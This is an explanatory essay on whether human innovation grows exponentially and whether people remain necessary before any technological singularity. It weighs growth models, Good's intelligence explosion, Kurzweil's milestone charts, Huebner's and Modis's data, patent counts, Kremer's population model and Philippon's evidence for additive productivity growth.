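# Whether human progress is exponential, and whether people remain necessary to build more powerful systems

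## The claim, its two parts, and the kinds of growth it refers to

The technological singularity is a supposed future point after which technology advances beyond human control or prediction. In most accounts, artificial intelligence brings it about by becoming so good at designing machines that progress no longer depends on people. Some who doubt such forecasts make a two-part claim: human innovation does not advance at anything close to an exponential rate, and people will remain necessary for building increasingly complex systems up to the moment when any singularity could occur.

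The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, came close to making both parts of the claim. He expected superhuman machine intelligence within 30 or 40 years but doubted that it would then undergo runaway exponential growth. He suggested that we might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves".

Either part could be true without the other. For computer chips, the claim about pace is false, but the claim about people has held. The number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially for decades after 1975, doubling about every two years. People did the research behind that growth, and it took more and more of them. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

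Conversely, machine intelligence could overtake human intelligence after linear or even slower growth, as Ihor Kendiukhov (2020) points out in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*. Suppose people score 100 on some measure of skill at designing computers, and a machine that scores 40 gains 5 points a year. The machine draws level in 12 years through linear growth alone, and people may then no longer be needed to design computers.

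### Four kinds of growth

Let A be the level of some technology and t the time in years. Linear growth adds the same amount every year (dA/dt = k), so the percentage rate falls as the level rises. Adding 0.1 is a 10% gain on a level of 1 but a 5% gain on a level of 2. Exponential growth is proportional to the current level (dA/dt = kA), so its percentage rate and doubling time stay constant. When k is 0.1, the doubling time is about seven years. In doubly exponential growth, the percentage rate itself grows exponentially at rate r, so doubling times shrink (dA/dt = k·e^(rt)·A). In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the level, in the simplest case in proportion to it (dA/dt = kA²).

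The table starts all four curves at a level of 1 and sets k and r to 0.1.

| Growth | Rule | Level after t years | Year 9 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | dA/dt = 0.1 | 1 + 0.1t | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Exponential | dA/dt = 0.1A | e^(0.1t) | 2.46 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| Doubly exponential | dA/dt = 0.1·e^(0.1t)·A | e^(e^(0.1t) − 1) | 4.30 | 5.57 | 595 |
| Hyperbolic | dA/dt = 0.1A² | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 10 | infinite | none |

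The hyperbolic curve reaches 10 in year 9 and infinity in year 10, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Going from 1 to 2 takes 5 years, from 2 to 4 takes 2.5 years, and from 4 to 8 takes 1.25 years. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into exactly 10 years. The doubly exponential curve also climbs steeply, but it has a finite value at every date.

Kendiukhov works through the general form dA/dt = kAⁿ, in which any exponent n above 1, not just the 2 in the hyperbolic rule, makes A infinite in finite time. An exponent of exactly 1 gives ordinary exponential growth. The date at which A becomes infinite is very sensitive to n. From the same starting point as in the table, his formula gives year 20 if n is 1.5 and year 100 if n is 1.1.

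Exponential growth alone does not produce a mathematical singularity, as Walsh shows with two functions. The function 2^t has a finite value and a finite slope at every date t, while 1/(1 − t) grows without bound as t approaches 1 from below.

Exponential growth can also be slow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) calculates that a quantity growing 2% a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes 20. He says this is why most writers who model an intelligence explosion (a self-sustaining process in which AI systems design better AI systems ever faster) choose hyperbolic growth. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

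No real quantity becomes infinite. Kendiukhov treats the infinite point as an idealisation that marks a change of regime, and the new regime can simply be slower growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model of world population in which continued hyperbolic growth led to an infinite number of people by 2026. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Then growth slowed, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

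Whether growth looks exponential also depends on the scale. Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line when intelligence is measured on a logarithmic scale. Similarly, a thousandfold increase in a chip's transistors is also about ten doublings, and whether a buyer got a thousandfold improvement or ten equal steps depends on what the buyer wanted the chip for. "Innovation", unlike transistors, has no units that one can count, so the claim about pace is neither true nor false until someone names the quantity being measured.

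### Three meanings of "singularity"

Writers use the word "singularity" for at least three different ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, distinguished them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and complained about people who treat them as one.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he imagined a machine good enough to design a better one, after which machines would take on all the problems of science and "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". His better-known statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which many later writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines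 is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design still better ones, and it would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out the recursion. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design one more intelligent than any they could design, and hence more intelligent than itself. Its successor can do the same. The argument requires only a machine that surpasses its makers at design and the assumption that each improvement makes another possible. It doesn't rely on a growth curve or on history.

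Good's loop can, however, turn existing exponential growth into hyperbolic growth. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", which is logically separate from the intelligence explosion. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. While the designers are human, growth is exponential. Once the designers are programs running on the computers they design, growth becomes hyperbolic, because each doubling also makes the designers faster. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years.

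Kendiukhov's model uses the same switch. While a human engineer of fixed intelligence improves the machine, the machine's intelligence, A, rises exponentially. Once the machine surpasses the engineer and takes over the work, it grows according to dA/dt = kA². He uses processor performance, doubling every 18 months, as a proxy for intelligence and assumes that people start 100 times ahead. The machine then catches up after about 10 years and reaches infinite intelligence 2.16 years later. The proxy is crude, and he offers the dates only as an illustration. He also shows that if the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of the designer's intelligence, growth after the switch is doubly exponential and there is no singularity. Growth before the switch is exponential in either case, so the record up to that point can't be used to predict which curve will follow.

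The singularity can also mean a limit on prediction. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called it "a point where our models must be discarded", because minds greater than ours would be driving events. This definition requires superhuman intelligence but no particular growth rate. But Vinge relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware to estimate the date, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

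Only the inventor Ray Kurzweil rests the argument itself on the historical record. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, holds that technological change has been exponential since technology began, and even doubly exponential, with the overall rate of progress now doubling about every decade. His evidence consists of long series of milestones and of computing prices. He describes the singularity as "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", though he grants that growth rates stay finite. But an exponential curve grows at the same percentage rate everywhere, so where it looks nearly vertical depends on how the axes are drawn. A doubly exponential curve does grow at a rising percentage rate, but it has no special date either. The date of Kurzweil's singularity depends instead on when change becomes too fast for unaided people to follow.

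So if the doubters are right about history, Kurzweil's argument fails and Vinge's date loses its support, but Good's reasoning is unaffected. Even a perfect exponential record would not support all three writers at once, because, as Yudkowsky observes, the strong versions of their ideas conflict. Extending the trend in chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, means predicting what Vinge calls unpredictable and assuming that the new machines do not speed up the trend.

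The claim about people, by contrast, is that Good's loop will not close any time soon. Without superhuman machines, we would not reach Vinge's limit on prediction either. When Vinge himself imagined a world without a singularity, he described hardware trends levelling off because of "our inability to automate the complexity of the design work".

### The argument in four premises

The argument for the claim uses two terms from economics. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of economic output that the amounts of capital and labour do not account for. If a country has 2% more machinery and 2% more labour than last year and produces 3% more, TFP has risen by about 1%. Economists often use TFP growth as a rough measure of technological progress. Research effort is the input to that progress, measured as the number of researchers or as research spending divided by a researcher's wage, which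 converts the money into an equivalent number of people.

Bloom and colleagues connect the two with an identity. Growth equals research effort multiplied by research productivity, which is the percentage growth each unit of effort brings. If research productivity halves while effort doubles, growth does not change, and output alone still looks like a smooth exponential. This is roughly what happened with chips. On their account, exponential growth continues because large increases in effort make up for falling productivity.

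Stated as premises and a conclusion, the doubters' argument runs:

1. Progress has not been exponential, or it has been exponential only because research effort grew fast.
2. Each further advance takes more knowledge and more work than the last.
3. Only people can still do some of that work.
4. Machines will not take over work faster than the work gets harder.

Therefore people remain necessary, and no singularity comes until premise 3 or premise 4 fails.

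Chalmers recommends this method because it shows exactly what an opponent has to deny. Here it also shows that the conclusion depends more on some premises than on others.

The "or" in premise 1 weakens it considerably. Someone who says that progress was exponential because the number of researchers kept growing has given up the original claim about pace. The weaker claim is still useful, since it means that the growth did not sustain itself and would have slowed if the number of researchers had stopped growing. But the conclusion does not depend on premise 1 in either form. If some of the work needs people, and machines are not closing the gap, then people remain necessary whatever the past growth rate was.

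Rising difficulty matters more because it determines how fast automation must advance to reduce the amount of human work. Suppose one advance takes 100 units of work and the next takes 200, with people doing 40 units each time and machines doing the rest. The human share falls from 40% to 20%, but the amount of human work stays the same. A falling human share is therefore weak evidence against premise 4 unless one also knows how fast the total is growing.

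The claim that people remain necessary does not by itself rule out a singularity. Kurzweil could accept it and still expect his trend to outpace people, since he expects them to merge with their machines. A process that needs people can also, in principle, grow hyperbolically if better technology keeps producing more people, who then produce better technology. Kendiukhov mentions models in which population and technology interact this way, and notes that world population followed a hyperbolic trend until about 1970. The argument therefore holds only if the supply of researchers does not grow hyperbolically again. That seems a safe assumption about human researchers, because population growth is slowing.

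Premise 3 can also be true of some kinds of work and not others. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides Good's loop into AI improving software, AI improving chip technology and AI improving chip production. It says automation will probably reach software first and chip production last, with the longest delays where factories have to be built. It also says software improvements alone might be enough for rapid, accelerating progress. If so, an intelligence explosion could begin in software while chip factories still needed people, and doubters would have to specify which work they mean.

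Even if machines took over all the work, a singularity would not necessarily follow. Each improvement would also have to lead to enough further improvement to keep the loop going. Walsh describes a system that can improve itself forever but never more than doubles its intelligence, because each gain is half the size of the one before.

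## Milestones, inventions and world output over the long run

Kurzweil bases his case for a singularity on the historical record, so the record can be used to test it. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), a collection of laws proposed by its contributors, he summarized his law of accelerating returns as "Innovation is multiplicative, not additive." He argues that each stage of evolution takes less time because it uses methods produced by the previous stage, and he counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution. For example, engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but later engineers used computers to design new ones. Investment adds a second feedback, because people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate itself. Each method eventually exhausts its potential and a new one takes over,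 which Kurzweil calls a paradigm shift.

Kurzweil estimates that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade and concludes that the 21st century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at its final rate reproduces this figure. The first decade gives 20 years of progress, the second gives 40, and so on up to 10,240 in the tenth, for a total of 20,460. Half of the century's progress would therefore come in the 2090s. If the rate doubles every decade, paradigm shifts in 2026 should be arriving almost six times as fast as in 2001. Nobody can check this, because there is no agreed way to count paradigm shifts.

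The argument has good measurements only for computing. Kurzweil plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from the 20th century. It doubled every three years before 1950 and every year by 2001. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip, covers only the last part of that period. He then treats computing as one example of a process that governs all technology.

But computing may be a special case, because a calculator still works when its parts are made a million times smaller, whereas a house has to be big enough to live in and an aircraft has to lift its passengers. For technology as a whole, Kurzweil relies heavily on a chart of milestones.

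### The milestone chart

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, plots events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The gap shrinks from two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells to 14 years between the personal computer and the Web. The points lie close to a straight line that falls towards the present.

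Kurzweil acknowledges that this version of the chart reflects his own view of the key developments. To show that the line doesn't depend on his choices, he also plots fifteen lists together, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Together they form a thicker line with the same trend.

But a straight line on these axes is easy to get. Suppose someone lists one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago. The gaps between events are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which make a perfectly straight line whatever the events were. Someone who did the same in the year 1000 would have got the same line, with the events getting closer together toward the year 1000.

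Strictly, such a line describes hyperbolic growth, not exponential growth. If the gap to the next event is always the same fraction of the time left until the date the chart was drawn, infinitely many events fit in before then, and their rate becomes infinite at that date.

People who compile lists of milestones have understandable reasons to include more events from recent centuries, since more records survive from those centuries and compilers know them well enough to divide them finely. In a combined list that Kurzweil uses, a single milestone covers the Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which appeared over more than 200 million years. In Kurzweil's own chart, the computer and the personal computer are separate events. If he divided early animal life as finely as he divides computing, the gaps between ancient events would shrink and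 the line on his chart would flatten.

Combining fifteen lists evens out individual quirks, but it can't remove a bias that the compilers share because they all looked back from roughly the same date. Some of the acceleration is certainly real, since no plausible list would show as much change in the first million years of stone tools as in the past thousand years. But the chart is poor evidence on whether change was still speeding up during the 20th century, which is the trend Kurzweil extrapolates.

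### Modis's test

In 2002 the physicist Theodore Modis merged events from thirteen sources into a list of 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil reprinted them as further evidence of acceleration, but Modis came to the opposite conclusion. Two decades later, in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis compared the forecasts with what had happened.

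Modis assumes that all 28 milestones are equally important. He measures the complexity that each one added as its importance divided by the time until the next, so a milestone followed by a 50-year gap added twice as much as one followed by a 100-year gap. He then fits an exponential curve and a logistic curve to these values. In the logistic case, total complexity follows an S-curve, and the amount that each milestone adds rises, peaks and falls. Each curve gives dates for future milestones.

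| Milestone | Date from the exponential fit | Date from the logistic fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

According to the exponential fit, five new milestones should have arrived by 2021, but Modis finds none. He sees many smaller advances since the 1990s but "nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy".

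This result refutes the straight line on Kurzweil's chart when it is extended past the present, but exponential growth in calendar time at a modest rate, with a few milestones per century, could still be consistent with it. Modis measures time in milestones rather than years, and on his exponential curve each gap between milestones is a little less than half as long as the one before. In calendar time, that is hyperbolic growth, with infinitely many milestones by about 2022.

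The choice between the two curves also depends on only one data point. Modis says that both describe the data about equally well except at the most recent point. The gaps between his last five milestones are 316, 123, 50 and 45 years. The exponential curve misses the last gap, which is only slightly shorter than the one before it.

Modis's selection of milestones is open to the same objection as Kurzweil's, because his data come from the same kind of lists, crowded with recent events. The midpoint of his logistic curve falls at the latest milestone, so he has to conclude that complexity, over the whole history of the universe, happens to peak in his own lifetime. He also relies on his own judgment of whether anything since the 1990s is as important as the internet.

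Much depends on how Modis groups events. He suggests that achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, together with a human mission to Mars, could make up a single milestone around 2033, just as his milestone for 1900 combines modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane. If the AI systems of the early 2020s were counted as a separate milestone, it would be about a decade too early to fit the logistic curve and more than a decade too late to fit the exponential.

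### Inventions and patents per head

Counting thousands of inventions makes the result less sensitive to any single choice. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number per year by world population. This rate was highest in the decade around 1845 and fell throughout the 20th century. The smooth curve he fitted to it peaks in 1873. He concluded that technology had reached 85% of an economic limit, beyond which further advances would cost too much, and would reach 95% in 2038.

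Huebner measures innovations per person, which can fall while innovation speeds up. He notes that the 20th century produced more innovations than the 19th, but that population grew faster. Since any number of people can use the same invention, the pace of progress depends on the total number of inventions, not the number per person. Huebner also cites estimates that world income per person rose almost tenfold while his measure was falling, from $850 in 1900 to $8,175 in 2000. He interprets his numbers as evidence that inventing has become harder for the average person, and they support that conclusion better than they support the claim that progress has slowed.

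Huebner's limit follows from his choice of a bell curve, which always has a finite total. He also fitted an exponential curve to the level of technology up to 1873. It grows by 0.7% a year, doubling about once a century. Extended to 2004, it reaches about 90, while his limited model reaches 85 on the same scale. The two models still give almost the same level of technology after 130 years and differ mainly in their forecasts.

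As a check, Huebner used patent counts, which don't require anyone to choose which inventions to include. He divided the number of US patents granted to US residents by the US population. The rate peaked in 1916. Ten-year averages fell from roughly 350 per million people around 1915 to roughly 250 around 1995, with an upturn in the 1990s. He took this as further evidence for a bell curve.

John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation and a believer in exponential progress, replied that the data stopped too early. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) reports that Smart included more recent years and found patents per head back at 95% of the 1915 peak. Smart also argued that lists of inventions miss progress inside familiar products. For example, a Ford Model T and a Toyota Prius are both cars, but the technology under the bonnet is very different. A forum post, *A Possible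 Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005), relays a suggestion from Smart's review that innovation may level off because people whose needs are met care less about new technology. A slowdown for that reason would not indicate a technical limit.

On patents, later data support Smart. *Patenting Prosperity*, a Brookings Institution report by Rothwell, Lobo and colleagues (2013), found that US inventors were patenting at the highest rate since the Industrial Revolution. More recently, the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) reported in *Knowledge and Technology Transfer* that US owners received 179,000 patents in 2019, the highest total so far, and 152,000 in 2024. With populations of about 328 million and 340 million, that is roughly 545 and 450 patents per million people. Both rates are far above 350, though the comparison is rough because NCSES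 counts patents by owner and Huebner by resident.

Patents therefore haven't followed Huebner's bell curve, but they don't fit an exponential well either. They rose from 350 to 545 per million people in 104 years, or 0.4% a year, with a long slump in between. The total number of patents, which also reflects population growth, rose by about 1.6% a year.

A record number of patents does not necessarily mean record progress. Rothwell and colleagues report that some scholars attribute the rise to laxer approval standards. They cite estimates that the average patent is worth over half a million dollars, although owners let 16% lapse after four years rather than pay a $900 fee. Vice's *Fundamental Innovation Peaked in 1870 and That's a Good Thing* describes research finding that about 40% of new patents refine older ones, a share that has barely changed since the 19th century. *Growth is Getting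 Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that US firms have been getting more patents per unit of research input, even though US productivity growth has been relatively flat.

### Population and output

Population and economic output are measured in agreed units, and for most of history both grew faster than exponentially. Von Foerster's 1960 model, in which world population becomes infinite in 2026, fitted past data very well. The astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner later gave a simpler version, in which world population in year t is 200 billion divided by (2025 − t).

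| Year | Formula (billions) | Population estimate (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1650 | 0.53 | about 0.5 |
| 1800 | 0.89 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 40 | 7.8 |

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation that assumes each person has the same chance of inventing something and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology then improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that when technology improves, population grows until income falls back to subsistence.

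In the simplest case, population P is proportional to the level of technology A. The growth rate of A is proportional to P, so the growth rate of P is too. That gives dP/dt = cP², the rule for hyperbolic growth. In von Hoerner's version, c is 1 divided by 200 billion, so a population of 1 billion grows by 0.5% a year, one of 2 billion by 1% and one of 4 billion by 2%.

Kremer also used a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the much larger population of Eurasia and Africa. By about 1500, when contact resumed, technology was most advanced in Eurasia and Africa, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. His model implies this order, though the comparison covers only four regions.

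Critics object that inventors have never been a fixed share of the population. Ancient Greece, Song China, Renaissance Italy and industrial England produced far more inventions than expected for their populations. Still, population and progress have risen together over the very long run. The Center for Global Development's *The Ultimate Resource Is Peaking* points out that world income per head grew fastest in the period when world population was largest.

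In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, similarly fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. His model includes random shocks, each of which changes the starting point for later growth, so it gives a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could either explode or collapse, not as a literal forecast.

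His fit partly depends on the population record, because nobody measured output for most of those 12,000 years. Economic historians estimate output largely by multiplying population by an assumed income near subsistence.

### The break in the 1960s

World population growth peaked in 1963 at a little over 2% a year and has since fallen below 1%. Kremer's loop required better technology to lead to more children, and in richer societies it stopped doing so, even though people had not run out of food or ideas. More children survived, so parents needed fewer births to have the family they wanted. Longer schooling made each child more expensive. Women's wages rose, so families gave up more income to raise a child, and contraception improved. The world average fell from about five children per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two now.

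Growth in world output also slowed. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output grew by about 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 and by about 3% a year over the following three decades.

Once economic growth no longer led to larger populations, it raised income per head. US income per head has grown by close to 2% a year since about 1870, despite two world wars and the Great Depression, and the other leading economies have settled near the same rate after catching up. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years. This growth is slow and its rate has not risen, but it is exponential, so the doubters' claim about pace is wrong for income per head in the leading economies. Economists dispute whether total factor productivity (TFP) has also grown exponentially or only by constant amounts.

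On Kremer's assumptions, the growth rate should have risen, because the number of researchers grew enormously. It didn't, probably because research productivity fell about as fast as the number of researchers rose, much as it did with chips. After birth rates fell, the number of researchers kept growing because countries educated more people and moved a larger share of them into research, and because more countries took up research. The steady 2% therefore depends on increases in schooling and in the share of people doing research that can't go on forever.

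The break may mean the acceleration is over. It lasted while new ideas led to more people, which hasn't happened in the richest countries for generations. The long record also may not be a single process heading for infinity. Population grew faster relative to its size in the last few millennia BC than in the first millennium AD, which doesn't fit one smooth hyperbola. Growth may instead have come in separate spurts, the largest of them caused by farming and industry. If so, growth will slow further when the number of researchers stops rising.

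Alternatively, the acceleration may have stopped only because population stopped responding to economic growth. Nothing in the record refutes the other half of Kremer's loop, in which more inventors produce more ideas. If machines could do research, a richer economy could build more researchers without waiting 25 years for each one to grow up and train. More output would again lead to more researchers, more ideas and more output. Huebner, who thought that innovation was declining, listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that might reverse the decline.

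For growth to become hyperbolic again, machines would have to do enough of the research that human researchers no longer limited its pace. The number of machine researchers would also have to grow fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Human population growth seems to have offset that difficulty for thousands of years, but technology was much less advanced then, and one person could still learn most of what was known about a craft.

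## Whether productivity grows exponentially or by constant amounts

Kurzweil calls innovation multiplicative, and most theories of economic growth agree with him. They assume that total factor productivity (TFP) grows by a constant percentage, so that each year's advance is larger than the last. In *Additive Growth*, the economist Thomas Philippon (2022) finds instead that TFP rises by roughly constant amounts for generations at a time, because new ideas "add to our stock of knowledge; they do not multiply it". If he is right, the doubters' claim that progress is not exponential holds for the broadest measure of technology that economists have.

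### What TFP measures

Economists can't observe TFP directly. They usually assume that output Y depends on capital K and labour L as Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where α is about 0.3. They measure everything except A, which is TFP, and solve for it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) that businesses produced 2.6% more in 2025 than in 2024. They used 2.7% more capital and 1.1% more labour, a weighted average of 1.7% more input. The remaining 0.8% is TFP growth (it isn't 0.9% because the figures are rounded).

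That remainder contains much besides technology. The notes to the official series, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes as FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), also list efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources. The series fell by 1.1% in 2022, surely not because American businesses lost knowledge. A better-educated workforce also raises TFP if statisticians count only hours worked, but not if they adjust labour for skill.

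TFP also misses knowledge that nobody has put to use. Inventors developed electric light, electric power and the internal combustion engine decades before the large rise in US productivity that Philippon traces to them. For similar reasons, *Report likelihood ratios*, a critique of Philippon posted on the forum LessWrong, objects to using TFP as a proxy for technology. Philippon's tests measure how much more an economy gets out of its capital and labour rather than how fast people learn.

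### A forecast from 1983

Philippon imagines two forecasters in 1983 who have US data on total factor productivity (TFP) going back to 1947. One fits an exponential curve, the other a straight line, and both forecast TFP to 2019. The straight line comes much closer to what happened. With TFP set to 1 in 1947, it rose by about 0.0245 a year throughout the period.

The table compares that line with two exponential curves. The first grows at 2.45% a year, the line's initial growth rate. The second grows at about 1.8% a year, so that it meets the line in both 1947 and 1983, which makes it closer to what the exponential forecaster would have drawn.

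| Year | Adding 0.0245 a year | Growth rate on the line | Compounding at 2.45% | Exponential matched to 1947 and 1983 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1947 | 1.00 | 2.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1965 | 1.44 | 1.7% | 1.55 | 1.37 |
| 1983 | 1.88 | 1.3% | 2.39 | 1.88 |
| 2001 | 2.32 | 1.1% | 3.70 | 2.58 |
| 2019 | 2.76 | 0.9% | 5.71 | 3.54 |

The matched exponential curve stays within about 5% of the straight line before 1983, but by 2019 it is 28% too high. We therefore can't learn much about which is right from a good fit to the earlier data. Economists have spent decades trying to explain why productivity growth slowed after the early postwar years. In Philippon's view, the slowdown needs no special explanation, because a constant gain is a smaller percentage of a higher level.

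A single forecast could succeed by luck, so Philippon also made one for every year from the start of the 20th century, using only the data available at the time. With each new year of data, he moved his estimate of the trend 5% of the way towards the latest change. For the US, the typical error ten years ahead was 8.6% of average TFP with the additive model and 10.7% with the exponential one. At twenty years, the errors were 14.5% and 20.9%. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30% to 60% higher, and it did worse in every country.

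The difference between exponential and linear growth is easier to see in fast-growing economies. Taiwan's total factor productivity rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017, in close to a straight line. The exponential model extrapolated each period of rapid growth, so its forecasts were too high.

But the yearly gain isn't constant everywhere. As a fraction of the US level in 1947, the euro area's productivity rose by 0.037 a year up to 1990 and by only 0.016 a year after that. Japan's yearly gain fell from 0.029 to 0.012. Philippon says this slowdown is larger than one would expect once a country has caught up. The additive model is a good default for forecasting, but it hasn't always held.

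### Why one advance might not speed up the next

The two models differ in how much an invention helps later inventors. In the additive model, an extra gain today raises TFP by the same amount forever. In the exponential model, the extra gain grows over time, because each later advance raises TFP by a percentage of a level that includes it.

Philippon asks what would have happened if the US productivity boom of the 1930s had come in the 1910s. In the exponential model, TFP today would be 58% higher and output per hour would be about twice as high. In the additive model, TFP would be about 10% higher and GDP about 15% higher. He finds the exponential model's result wildly implausible. His judgment rests on intuition, but the example does show how large an effect the textbook assumption of exponential growth implies.

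Philippon also discusses a common argument for exponential growth, that a microscope helps researchers discover new medicines. If a microscope leads to new molecules, and those improve health, the benefit is single and limited. For growth to be exponential, the new molecules would also have to help people build better microscopes, and so on. Computer chips come closest to such a loop. In services, he thinks one is all but impossible "short of a true AI revolution".

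### Why output per hour still curves upward

Even when TFP grows linearly, living standards rise by increasing amounts, because businesses respond to better technology by investing. When TFP rises, an extra machine produces more, so firms buy machines until the return on the last one falls back to its cost. In the standard model, output per hour then rises in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)), where A is TFP and α is capital's share of income. If α is 0.3, this is A^1.43. Raising TFP from 1 to 2 then lifts output per hour from 1 to 2.7, a gain of 1.7, and raising it from 2 to 3 lifts output per hour to 4.8, a gain of 2.1.

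The percentage growth rate still falls, because it is 1.43 times the growth rate of TFP. On the postwar line, it drops from about 3.5% in 1947 to 1.3% in 2019. People get richer by a larger amount each year, but the growth rate slowly approaches zero. Philippon's additive forecast for output per hour, again made from data up to 1983, curves upward and matches the later figures, while the exponential forecast is too high.

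US income per head has grown steadily at almost 2% a year since about 1870, which seems to conflict with linear productivity growth, but straight lines can produce that average too. According to Philippon, US TFP followed one line from 1890 to about 1933 and a much steeper one afterwards. The percentage growth rate fell along each line, but the switch to the steeper line keeps the average for the whole period at about 1.5% a year, which implies roughly 2% for output per hour. He also finds that a quadratic curve fits US GDP per head since 1890 slightly better than an exponential, which misses the final value of around $60,000 by about $8,000. So income per head can look exponential for well over a century even if technology isn't growing exponentially.

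The choice of model greatly affects long forecasts. Philippon calculates that, if the population stayed constant, US GDP would double between 2020 and 2060 under the exponential model and rise by 59% under the additive one.

Even 59% may be too optimistic, because part of the past gain came from changes that can't be repeated. The US series that rises in a straight line includes the effects of better schooling. When Philippon removes those effects, the yearly gains seem to shrink slightly over time, though the decline isn't statistically significant. He also cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of growth in US output per worker since 1960 came from women and black men entering work that suited their talents.

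### Steeper lines after each industrial revolution

No single straight line fits several centuries of productivity. For the period before 1914, Philippon uses data from Britain, then the technological leader, and estimates TFP from GDP per head because there are no good figures on hours worked. He finds almost no growth until the second half of the 1600s, then a series of linear trends, each steeper than the last.

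| Period and country | TFP gain per year (1890 level = 1) | Gain as a share of TFP when the line began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, about 1650 to 1830 | 0.0014 | 0.35% |
| Britain, 1830 to 1914 | 0.0058 | 0.82% |
| US, 1890 to 1933 | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| US, 1933 to 2019 | 0.057 | 3.3% |

The earliest break may partly reflect longer working hours, which would raise GDP per head without any new technology. Philippon links the later breaks to general-purpose technologies, which change how most industries work. The break around 1930 came when factories and households adopted electricity on a large scale.

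A line that gets steeper at each break curves upward over the centuries. *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, a post on the history of technology blog The Roots of Progress, accepts Philippon's evidence for the 20th century but objects that he leaves the breaks largely unexplained. Philippon suggests that each year has a fixed chance, between 0.5% and 1%, of starting a new line. If the chance is fixed, breaks shouldn't come closer together over time, yet the very long record suggests that growth has sped up. He also doesn't explain how large each break should be, or why computers haven't caused one.

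The objection matters because Philippon's own model is exponential in the long run. Each break sets the yearly gain as a percentage of TFP at the time, so a richer economy gets a bigger gain. The breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930 set it at an average of 1.5%. If breaks of that size come every 133 years on average, expected TFP eventually grows by roughly 0.75% a year, compounded. The disagreement with Kurzweil is therefore about timing. Most inventions add to TFP, while a rare few, such as electricity, increase how much later inventions add.

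Three breaks are too few to estimate how often breaks happen. The record since the 1930s therefore supports the doubters on the claim about pace much better than the record since 1650 does.

### How strongly the data favour a line

Comparing forecast errors shows which model did better, but not how confident we should be that it is right. *Report likelihood ratios* tries to address this by calculating how probable the observed data are under each model. For US TFP since 1954, the data are about 50 times as probable under linear growth as under exponential growth.

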